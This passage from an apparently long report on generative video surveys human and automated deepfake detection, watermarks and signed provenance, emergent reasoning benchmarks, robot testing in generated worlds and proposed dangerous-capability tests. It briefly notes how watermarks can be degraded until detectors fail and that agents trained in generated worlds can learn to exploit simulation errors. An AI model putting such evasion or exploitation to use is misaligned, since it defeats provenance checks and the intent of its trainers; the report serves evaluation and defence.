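| Xue and colleagues | 973 US adults | Sora 2, Veo 3, Midjourney | 62.5% of all clips |
| Liang and colleagues | 20 reviewers | Nine generators | 60% of fakes, 72% of real clips |

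People did somewhat better than chance in the first three experiments, where guessing would get half the answers right. Results varied widely between generators. Liang and colleagues' reviewers recognised 76% of the clips from the open model OmniWeaving but only 45% from Kling and 41% from Seedance 2.0. They labelled more than half of Seedance's clips real. About 4% of the fakes (633 clips) fooled five reviewers in a row.

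In the experiment by Sarfraz and colleagues, viewers recognised 79% of the clips that LTX Video made from an image but only 43% of those Veo 3 made from text. This doesn't establish that clips made from text are harder to spot, because each technique had only six clips and used a different model, and Veo 3 may be the better generator.

People probably do worse in ordinary life than all of these numbers suggest. The participants knew that some clips were fake and were looking for them, while someone scrolling through a feed usually isn't. Liang and colleagues' reviewers also had thousands of clips to practise on. However, three of the experiments removed the sound, and a strange voice might have given some fakes away. For sound alone, CBS News' *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn* (2026) cites the security firm Doppel's claim that fewer than 10%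 of people can recognise an audio deepfake. Guessing would get 50% on a simple choice between real and fake, so Doppel must be measuring something else.

Xue and colleagues also asked whether people could judge their own accuracy. On average, participants expected to get 62% right, almost exactly their actual score, but they ranked themselves about 13 percentile points too high against other Americans. People who were too certain about individual clips were more willing to share them and more inclined to call clips human-made. The experiment measured what people said they would share, and the correlation doesn't prove that certainty causes sharing. If it does, teaching people to doubt a particular judgment may do more good than teaching them to look for visual flaws such as odd hands and flickering edges.

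### Dismissing true recordings

Once people know that anyone can fake a video, a person caught on camera can say that the recording is fake. Researchers call this the liar's dividend. The argument consists of two separate claims: that viewers become more suspicious of real footage, and that liars can benefit from this suspicion.

There is decent evidence that viewers often doubt real footage. Liang and colleagues' reviewers labelled real crisis clips as generated 23% of the time. In the experiment by Sarfraz and colleagues, viewers mistook real nature footage for AI slightly more than half the time. The paper concludes that people tend to assume a video is synthetic, but on average its viewers leaned slightly the other way, calling 36% of the real clips AI and about 43% of the AI clips real. Xue and colleagues found almost no lean in either direction.

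Doubt can do a lot of damage even when viewers have no general tendency to call clips fake, because most footage is still real. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 clips in a feed are fake and that viewers do as well as Liang and colleagues' reviewers. They would correctly identify about 30 of the fakes but also call about 217 real clips fake, so nearly nine in ten of the clips they called fake would be real.

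The second claim has weaker support. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about a real scandal involving a politician, then about the politician's response. Politicians who dismissed a written report of the scandal as misinformation kept more support than those who said nothing, but the same response mostly failed when participants saw the scandal on video.

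That is reassuring about video, but the data are from 2020 to 2022, when hardly anyone had seen a convincing generated clip, so the excuse may work better now. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) quotes experts who were worried about this before the midterms. Repeating the video experiment with today's public would be fairly cheap and would provide stronger evidence than the experts' opinions.

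### Watermarks and signed records

An invisible watermark is a faint pattern that a generator adds to its clips so that matching software can recognise them later. Google's Veo 3 adds one called SynthID. In a simple kind of watermark, the generator makes each pixel slightly brighter or darker according to a secret pattern. The detector adds up the brightness of the pixels that the pattern should have brightened and subtracts the rest. The picture itself mostly cancels out, while the watermark accumulates:

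z = a·√n / σ

Here a is the change to each pixel, n is the number of pixels, σ is how much brightness normally varies between pixels, and z is how far the result is from what chance would produce. If a is 1 on a scale of 256, σ is 50 and n is a million, z is 20, which practically never happens by chance. If compression destroys nine-tenths of the pattern, z falls to 2, and about one unmarked clip in 44 would score at least that high. Real watermarks use more elaborate patterns and many frames to survive compression, but someone determined to remove one can keep damaging the clip until the detector fails.

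The larger weakness is that a watermark identifies only clips from developers who add one. Someone who runs an open-weight generator can leave it out, so a clip without a watermark could be real or fake. An attacker who learns to copy the watermark could also add it to real footage to make that footage seem fake.

Signed records of origin help people prove where a recording came from. The main standard is C2PA. A camera or generator computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone alters the file, the fingerprint no longer matches. Editing software can add its own signed entry, leaving a history of the changes.

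A record of this kind is easy to lose, since a screen recording doesn't copy it and platforms may remove it when people upload a clip. It also authenticates only the device, so someone can get a signed record for a fake by filming a screen that is playing it. Signed records are still the best answer to the liar's dividend, because a news agency can use them to defend a real recording. They do little against hoaxers as long as most real footage is unsigned, because an unsigned fake doesn't stand out.

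### Trained detectors

A detector is a model trained on real and generated clips to tell them apart. It works without cooperation from whoever made the clip. But it learns to recognize the traces left by the generators in its training data, and a new generator may leave different ones.

Liang and colleagues tested seven conventional detectors on clips from their nine generators. They measured AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher suspicion score than a random real clip. Guessing scores 50%. In earlier published tests, these detectors scored between 68% and 99%. On the new clips, their average score for each generator was between 44% and 57%. When set to raise false alarms on 5% of real clips, the detectors caught between 3% and 8% of the fakes, about as many as random flagging would catch. Their ranking in earlier tests was also a poor guide to which would do best on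 the new clips.

General-purpose AI models did a little better. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 63% right, averaged over real and fake clips, but only 54% when the fake clips came from Seedance 2.0.

Skyra, a language model fine-tuned to detect generated video, had learned to use clip length as a shortcut. It receives a clip's frames with their timestamps, and in its training data, ending at exactly 5.00 seconds was a clue to whether a clip was generated. When Liang and colleagues set the length of one generator's clips to about five seconds, the share that Skyra caught rose from 34% to 96%. They then replaced the timestamps with frame numbers without changing the images, and Skyra's accuracy on the whole benchmark fell from 69% to 54%.

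Sharing a clip makes detection even harder. When Liang and colleagues simulated what happens to a clip as it spreads on social media, the share of fakes caught by the fine-tuned detectors fell from 46% to 1.4% across five setups. A detector that works on the original file could therefore fail on the copy that a platform or journalist sees.

Other researchers report much better results. In *Beyond Generator-Specific Shortcuts* (2026), the best of nine detectors was right 99% of the time on CogVideoX, 98% on Kling and 91% on OpenAI's Sora, although it hadn't been trained on videos from any of them. Another detector, in *AIGC Video Detection based on the fusion of spatial-frequency-optical flow multimodal features* (2026), scored 86% on videos from one generator it hadn't been trained on, but did poorly on Sora, Veo and Jimeng. On a public dataset, it scored 97% in one category and 37% on clips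 that a similar model had made from images.

Detectors can therefore generalise to some new generators, but a high score on one test set is weak evidence of a high score on another. Liang and colleagues' test is probably closer to the conditions of a real hoax, because it uses newer generators and real crisis footage. They also encoded real and fake clips the same way, so detectors couldn't use the file format as a clue.

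Even a detector with the best of these scores would wrongly flag many real clips on a large platform. If one upload in 100 is fake, a detector that is right 98% of the time on both real and fake clips will flag about two real clips for every fake it catches. OpenAI's filters for Sora 2 would similarly block many harmless clips. A platform could use such a detector to choose which clips people should check, but not to label or remove clips automatically.

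### What testing before release could have foreseen

Developers could have predicted most of the content. They knew that generators can put a real face into a new scene, and they can measure how often theirs does so. They could also have run Liang and colleagues' experiment, which needed only 20 reviewers, to learn how often their clips pass for real crisis footage and how often their filters block a request. Five commercial generators together returned about 95.5% of the clips that the researchers requested. The requests were plain descriptions of real events, so they contained few of the violent or sexual words that a filter might look for.

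Child abuse imagery is harder to test for, because making it is a crime even when the child doesn't exist. Testers without special legal permission can check separately whether a model generates adult nudity and whether it generates realistic children, and assume that a model that can do both can combine them. For an open-weight model, they also have to consider what it could do after someone else trains it further.

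Tests of live fraud would have to measure delay, realism, and how well a cloned voice and face work together. Losses also depend on factors outside the model, such as how quickly a bank can stop a transfer.

Nobody could have predicted from testing a generator that campaigns' use of generated video would grow from almost nothing to $187 million in two years, or that voters would be mostly indifferent. The growth depended on price, the lack of a federal rule, and what campaigns thought they could get away with. Testing also could not have predicted that abuse imagery would appear on AI companion sites and in adverts on mainstream social media, where the IWF found it in 2025.

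The harm a video model can do depends partly on the design of the product built around it. Another company could offer a model as capable as Sora 2 without OpenAI's rules on consent and uploads. The two models would get the same score for realism, but the other company's product would make it much easier to put a stranger in a video. Testers therefore need to examine the finished product as well as the model.

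## Abilities that video models acquire without being trained for them

Besides making harmful clips, video models can do things nobody trained them to do, such as solving mazes. If these abilities keep growing, evaluators will have to look for dangerous capabilities in video models as they do in language models.

### Solving a task by making a video of it

To continue a clip plausibly, a video model has to predict where one object ends and another begins, and what falls when a hand lets go. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether Google's Veo 3 could apply such knowledge to tasks it wasn't trained for. "Zero-shot" means the model gets an instruction but no worked examples or extra training.

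The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, gave the model an image and a written instruction. The model generated an eight-second clip with the image as its first frame, and the answer appeared in the clip. For a maze, the image showed a red circle at the start and a green one at the goal, and the instruction was to slide the red circle along the white path without crossing the black walls.

The researchers made 18,384 clips. Of these, 744 covered 62 tasks, with 12 attempts at each, and they judged these results themselves. Veo 3 sharpened a blurred photo in all 12 attempts and traced the edges in a picture in 11, but it popped numbered bubbles in the right order in only one. The remaining clips covered seven tasks that the researchers measured more carefully, mostly to compare Veo 3 with Veo 2, which Google had announced five months earlier.

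Software tracked the red circle through each maze clip frame by frame and rejected the clip if the circle crossed a wall or the goal moved. With ten attempts at each 5×5 maze, Veo 3 solved 78% of the mazes at least once and Veo 2 solved 14%. If all the mazes were equally hard, these results would imply a success rate per attempt of about 14% for Veo 3 and about 1.5% for Veo 2.

In the symmetry test, the image showed a coloured pattern on the left half of a grid, and the model had to mirror it on the right with every cell correct. Veo 3 did much better than Veo 2, but its score depended heavily on how the prompt was worded. It completed 68% of random patterns and 48% of familiar shapes with the best of ten prompts, but only 4% and 8% with the worst prompt for each. A tester who used a bad prompt would have concluded that the model could hardly do the task. Veo often keeps changing the picture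 after it has solved the problem. These figures count the best frame in each clip, and a user wouldn't know in advance which frame that was.

Veo 3 also had to separate the animals in a picture and line them up. With ten attempts per picture, it got the number of animals right at least once for up to 93% of the pictures. This is less impressive than it looks, because there were only nine possible answers, and ten random guesses would include the right one 69% of the time.

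A language model may account for some of these results. Google's service uses one to rewrite the user's prompt before the video model receives it, and the researchers think the language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro alone couldn't reliably solve the mazes or the symmetry puzzles from the image, so the video model probably solved those.

### Harder benchmarks

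Other researchers soon built benchmarks to measure these abilities more systematically. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced Gen-ViRe, a benchmark of 72 prompts covering 24 kinds of task. Seven generators made five clips for each prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored them. The prompts gave a goal but not the method. In one, a robot had to fetch paper towels from a kitchen, and the model had to infer from the picture that a stool was in the way.

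OpenAI's Sora 2 had the highest average score, 0.56 out of 1, but in its clips a dog walked through a closed glass door and paper towels appeared from nowhere. When shown an object changing colour, Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 could change another object in the same way, but they failed when the change was a rotation. Wiedemer's team had found the same weakness in Veo 3, which usually rotated the object but not in the way the example showed. Taking Veo 3's most common answer over ten attempts lowered its score, because it kept making the same mistake.

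In *WorldReasonBench* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), the model receives a picture and an action and has to show what happens next. There are 436 cases, each with five to seven questions about the clip. One AI model answers the questions from the clip, and another checks the answers. The main score is:

Score = A^0.8 × D^0.2

A is the share of all questions answered correctly, and D is the average accuracy on questions about the order of events and their causes. A generator with an A of 60% but a D of only 20% would score 48%, so looking right in still frames isn't enough to score well.

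ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 had the highest score, 39.8 out of 100, while the best open model scored 17.9. Logic was the hardest area, with no model scoring above 31.7. Wu and colleagues also had an AI judge rate the clips, with 60% of the rating based on visual appeal and consistency over time. In scenes about people, Kling's clips were convincing enough to get 87.2 on this rating, but they got only 32.5 on the main score because what happened in them was often wrong.

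*VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses realistic pictures because models might fail on line drawings simply for lack of practice with them. The benchmark has 810 problems of 27 kinds, such as driving a toy car through a maze or packing a beach bag without putting an open glass of lemonade in it. A clip gets 1 for completing the task, 0.5 for partial progress and 0 for failure. This is multiplied by a score for following the rules, which is the average of 1/(x + 1) across the rules, where x is the number of times the clip breaks each rule. A clip that completes the task but breaks one of five rules once scores 0.9. A clip in which nothing moves scores 0 even if it breaks no rules.

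Seedance 2.0 led again, with 51.0 out of 100. Only 14.0% of its clips were perfect, while people solved 97.1% of the problems. The comparison slightly favors people, because they could draw or describe a solution instead of animating it.

| Benchmark | Published | Design | Best score | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen-ViRe | November 2025 | 72 prompts, 24 kinds of task | Sora 2, 0.56 out of 1 | Objects pass through solid barriers, and models miss abstract rules |
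| WorldReasonBench | May 2026 | 436 predictions of what happens next | Seedance 2.0, 39.8 out of 100 | Convincing clips with the wrong events or causes |
| VGI-Bench | August 2026 | 810 problems, 27 kinds of task | Seedance 2.0, 51.0 out of 100 | Broken rules, impossible physics, and objects that appear or change |

The scores don't form a trend, because the tasks and the scoring differ. VGI-Bench also includes only the kinds of task where at least one generator solved a sample problem and at least one failed, so its scores partly reflect how the tasks were selected. Its AI judge agreed with people only 73% of the time about which of two clips was better.

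### Whether a convincing clip shows understanding

One convincing clip is weak evidence that a model understands what it shows, because a model trained on thousands of videos of falling apples can produce another by imitating them. The maze results are better evidence. Software generated the 5×5 mazes at random, so Veo 3 could hardly have memorized the solutions, and software also checked the whole route.

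Other results look more like a resemblance to problem-solving. When the researchers asked for a clip of a person getting a walnut out of an aquarium, Veo 3 showed the person using a tool to retrieve it in 11 of 12 attempts. In all but one of those, something passed through the glass. The model had learned how such a scene usually ends, but its clips often violated the physical constraints that make the task difficult.

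He and colleagues looked for the cause of such failures. When they described the full solution in the prompt, scores rose only a little, so the models often can't carry out a plan even when they have one. Showing the same puzzles as line drawings changed the ranking of the models.

The researchers also decoded unfinished clips from four open models at several stages of noise removal and compared the solution at each stage with the one before. A wrong solution became right less than 1% of the time, but between some stages it changed to a different wrong solution about a quarter of the time. These models seem to settle on an answer early and then mostly add detail.

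Video models have therefore learned some regularities that they can apply to new scenes, though unreliably. As with language models, repeated attempts help only a user who can recognise a success. Anyone can see whether a red circle has crossed a wall, but a novice who generates ten demonstrations of a laboratory procedure may not know which one to follow.

Further training can improve these abilities considerably. He and colleagues tested a version of the open model Wan 2.2 that other researchers had trained on a million synthetic puzzles. It scored about 40 overall, compared with 22 for the original. The score rose from 15 to 56 on tasks similar to the training puzzles, but only from 29 to 35 on unrelated tasks. Testers of open video models therefore need to fine-tune them on the skill they are testing, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

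### Testing robots inside generated video

A model that predicts what happens next can also serve as a simulator. Google DeepMind has used Veo this way to test robot policies, the programs that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Trials on real robots are slow, and a trial to find out whether a robot would injure someone could injure someone. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, fine-tuned Veo 2 on robot data so that it could predict what a robot's four cameras would record after a given movement. Each test runs in a loop:

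1. The policy receives the camera images and an instruction, such as putting a banana in a bowl, and chooses the next movements.
2. Veo generates the images that the cameras would record if the robot made those movements.
3. The policy receives the generated images and chooses again, until eight seconds of video are complete.
4. A person watches the clip and decides whether the robot succeeded.

The researchers checked the predictions against more than 1,600 trials with a real two-armed robot. They compared eight versions of a policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, but the success rates it predicted were too low. A developer could use the simulator to choose the better of two policies, but not to estimate how often either would succeed.

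The simulator was also useful for unfamiliar scenes. The researchers used an image editor to add coloured cloths, soft toys or new objects to the pictures, then built matching scenes with real objects. The simulator correctly predicted that the toys would cause the least trouble and the new objects the most. For the best policy, the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. The clips also suggested that many failures happened because the robot reached for a more familiar object, such as a banana when the instruction was to put a pink brush in the bowl.

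The researchers looked for unsafe behaviour by creating scenes with a hazard that the policy had to detect without being told. When given the instruction "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot hit a person's hand. In another scene it closed a laptop with a pair of scissors inside. The researchers then recreated these scenes with props, and the real robot made the same mistakes.

This shows that the simulator can find real dangers, but not how many it misses. Objects sometimes appeared from nowhere, and contact with small objects was hard to simulate. The simulations also lasted only eight seconds, and longer ones have more time to go wrong. If a generated scene had a 99% chance of staying accurate through each second, it would have a 92% chance of staying accurate for eight seconds but only a 55% chance for a minute. If the simulator finds no dangers, that is a reason to begin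 careful trials on a real robot, but it doesn't replace them.

### Worlds that respond to actions

Most video generators produce a whole clip at once, so nobody can act inside it. An interactive world model instead generates the next moment in response to each action. In December 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) introduced Genie 2, which could turn one image into a 3D world for a person or AI agent to explore with a keyboard and mouse. The company presented it as a way to train and evaluate agents.

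According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, the current version creates photorealistic worlds from text and images, and users can explore and change these worlds in real time. *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced on November 18 that subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan could use it, with sound and real-time editing.

Developers who train an agent this way can generate a new world for every attempt at a task, so the agent can practise in far more places than programmers could build by hand. But the agent can also learn to rely on errors in these worlds. If a robot arm can pass through a table in the generated world, training may reward the agent for moving it that way, and a real arm will hit the table when the agent makes the same movement.

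Some researchers doubt that generated worlds will ever be accurate enough. The Decoder's *Deepmind says video models for visual tasks could become what LLMs are* reports that Yann LeCun, then at Meta, considered generative world models a dead end. He prefers systems such as V-JEPA 2, which predict a compact description of what will happen instead of every pixel. The robot trials count against the strongest form of this view, because a generated world was accurate enough to rank policies. But the trials covered only short tabletop tasks, so LeCun could still be right about longer, more complicated ones.

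### What a dangerous-capability test might contain

Nearly all the evidence on these abilities comes from harmless tasks. The dangers below are conjecture, and so are the tests for them.

One possible danger is visual instruction. Some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading, and in the laboratory trial with 153 novices, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A model that could accurately demonstrate any procedure, including those no website would host a video of, might help a novice more than a chatbot can. Veo 3 was far from able to do this. When Wiedemer and colleagues asked it for a montage of each step in rolling a burrito, 3 of 12 clips succeeded, and its clips of tying a knot and folding a T-shirt were physically impossible.

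Testers could measure this danger with harmless procedures that require similar hand skills, such as transferring liquids without contaminating them. They would randomly assign novices to a generated demonstration, written instructions or an ordinary training video, and compare how many in each group completed the procedure. Experts would also check every step in the generated clips, since novices could do worse with a convincing but wrong demonstration than with none. The test should include a language model that writes the steps for the video model, because an attacker could combine the two. VGI-Bench's experiment with full solutions suggests that today's video models would often get the steps wrong even with this help.

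A video model might also plan a robot's actions. Given a photo of a room and a goal, it would generate a clip of the robot doing the job, and other software would turn the clip into movements. Veo 3 generated plausible clips of robot hands opening a jar in all 12 attempts, but the researchers didn't try the movements on a robot. Veo 3 also failed to plan how to get a sofa through a doorway. Researchers could test this ability by counting how often such plans work on a real robot or in a conventional physics simulator. Testing the plan in the same video model would be a mistake, because the model could repeat the error that made the plan look feasible.

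The third possibility is manipulation tailored to each viewer. A language model would choose the argument most likely to persuade a particular person, and the video model would supply a face and voice that the person trusts. Ordinary political video changed attitudes only slightly more than a transcript did, but those messages weren't tailored. A trial could compare four groups, who would see either a tailored or a general message, as either text or video. The result of interest is:

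Extra effect = (tailored video − general video) − (tailored text − general text)

Each term is the share of people in that group whom the message persuades. If the result is positive, tailoring helps video more than it helps text. The messages could be about something harmless, such as which of two charities should receive a donation.

Such a trial would need many people. A common rule for comparing two groups is that each needs about 16 × p(1 − p)/d² people, where p is the share persuaded and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. If p is about 50% and d is two percentage points, each group needs about 10,000 people. Measuring the extra effect means comparing two differences, which requires about 20,000 people in each of the four groups. A smaller trial could detect only a large effect, but a large effect is probably what a developer should worry about first.

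### Whether developers' frameworks cover video models

The thresholds in Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks describe harms and the abilities that lead to them, and none is specific to video. A video model that gave someone enough help with a weapon would therefore seem to cross a threshold just as a chatbot would.

Developers report dangerous-capability tests inconsistently. Google reported them for Veo 3 but not for the newer Gemini Omni Flash, and OpenAI reported none for Sora 2. Both companies may have run tests that they didn't publish.

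The largest gap is in manipulation. Video seems most likely to add something there that text can't, but only Google has a separate threshold for it. None of the three frameworks applies to ByteDance, whose Seedance 2.0 had the best score on two of the three benchmarks.

Developers could start by asking each new model for the same set of harmless demonstrations, such as rolling a burrito or tying a knot, using the best prompts they can find and several attempts at each. Once most of the clips are correct, it would be worth paying for trials with thousands of people to measure whether viewers can learn from them.
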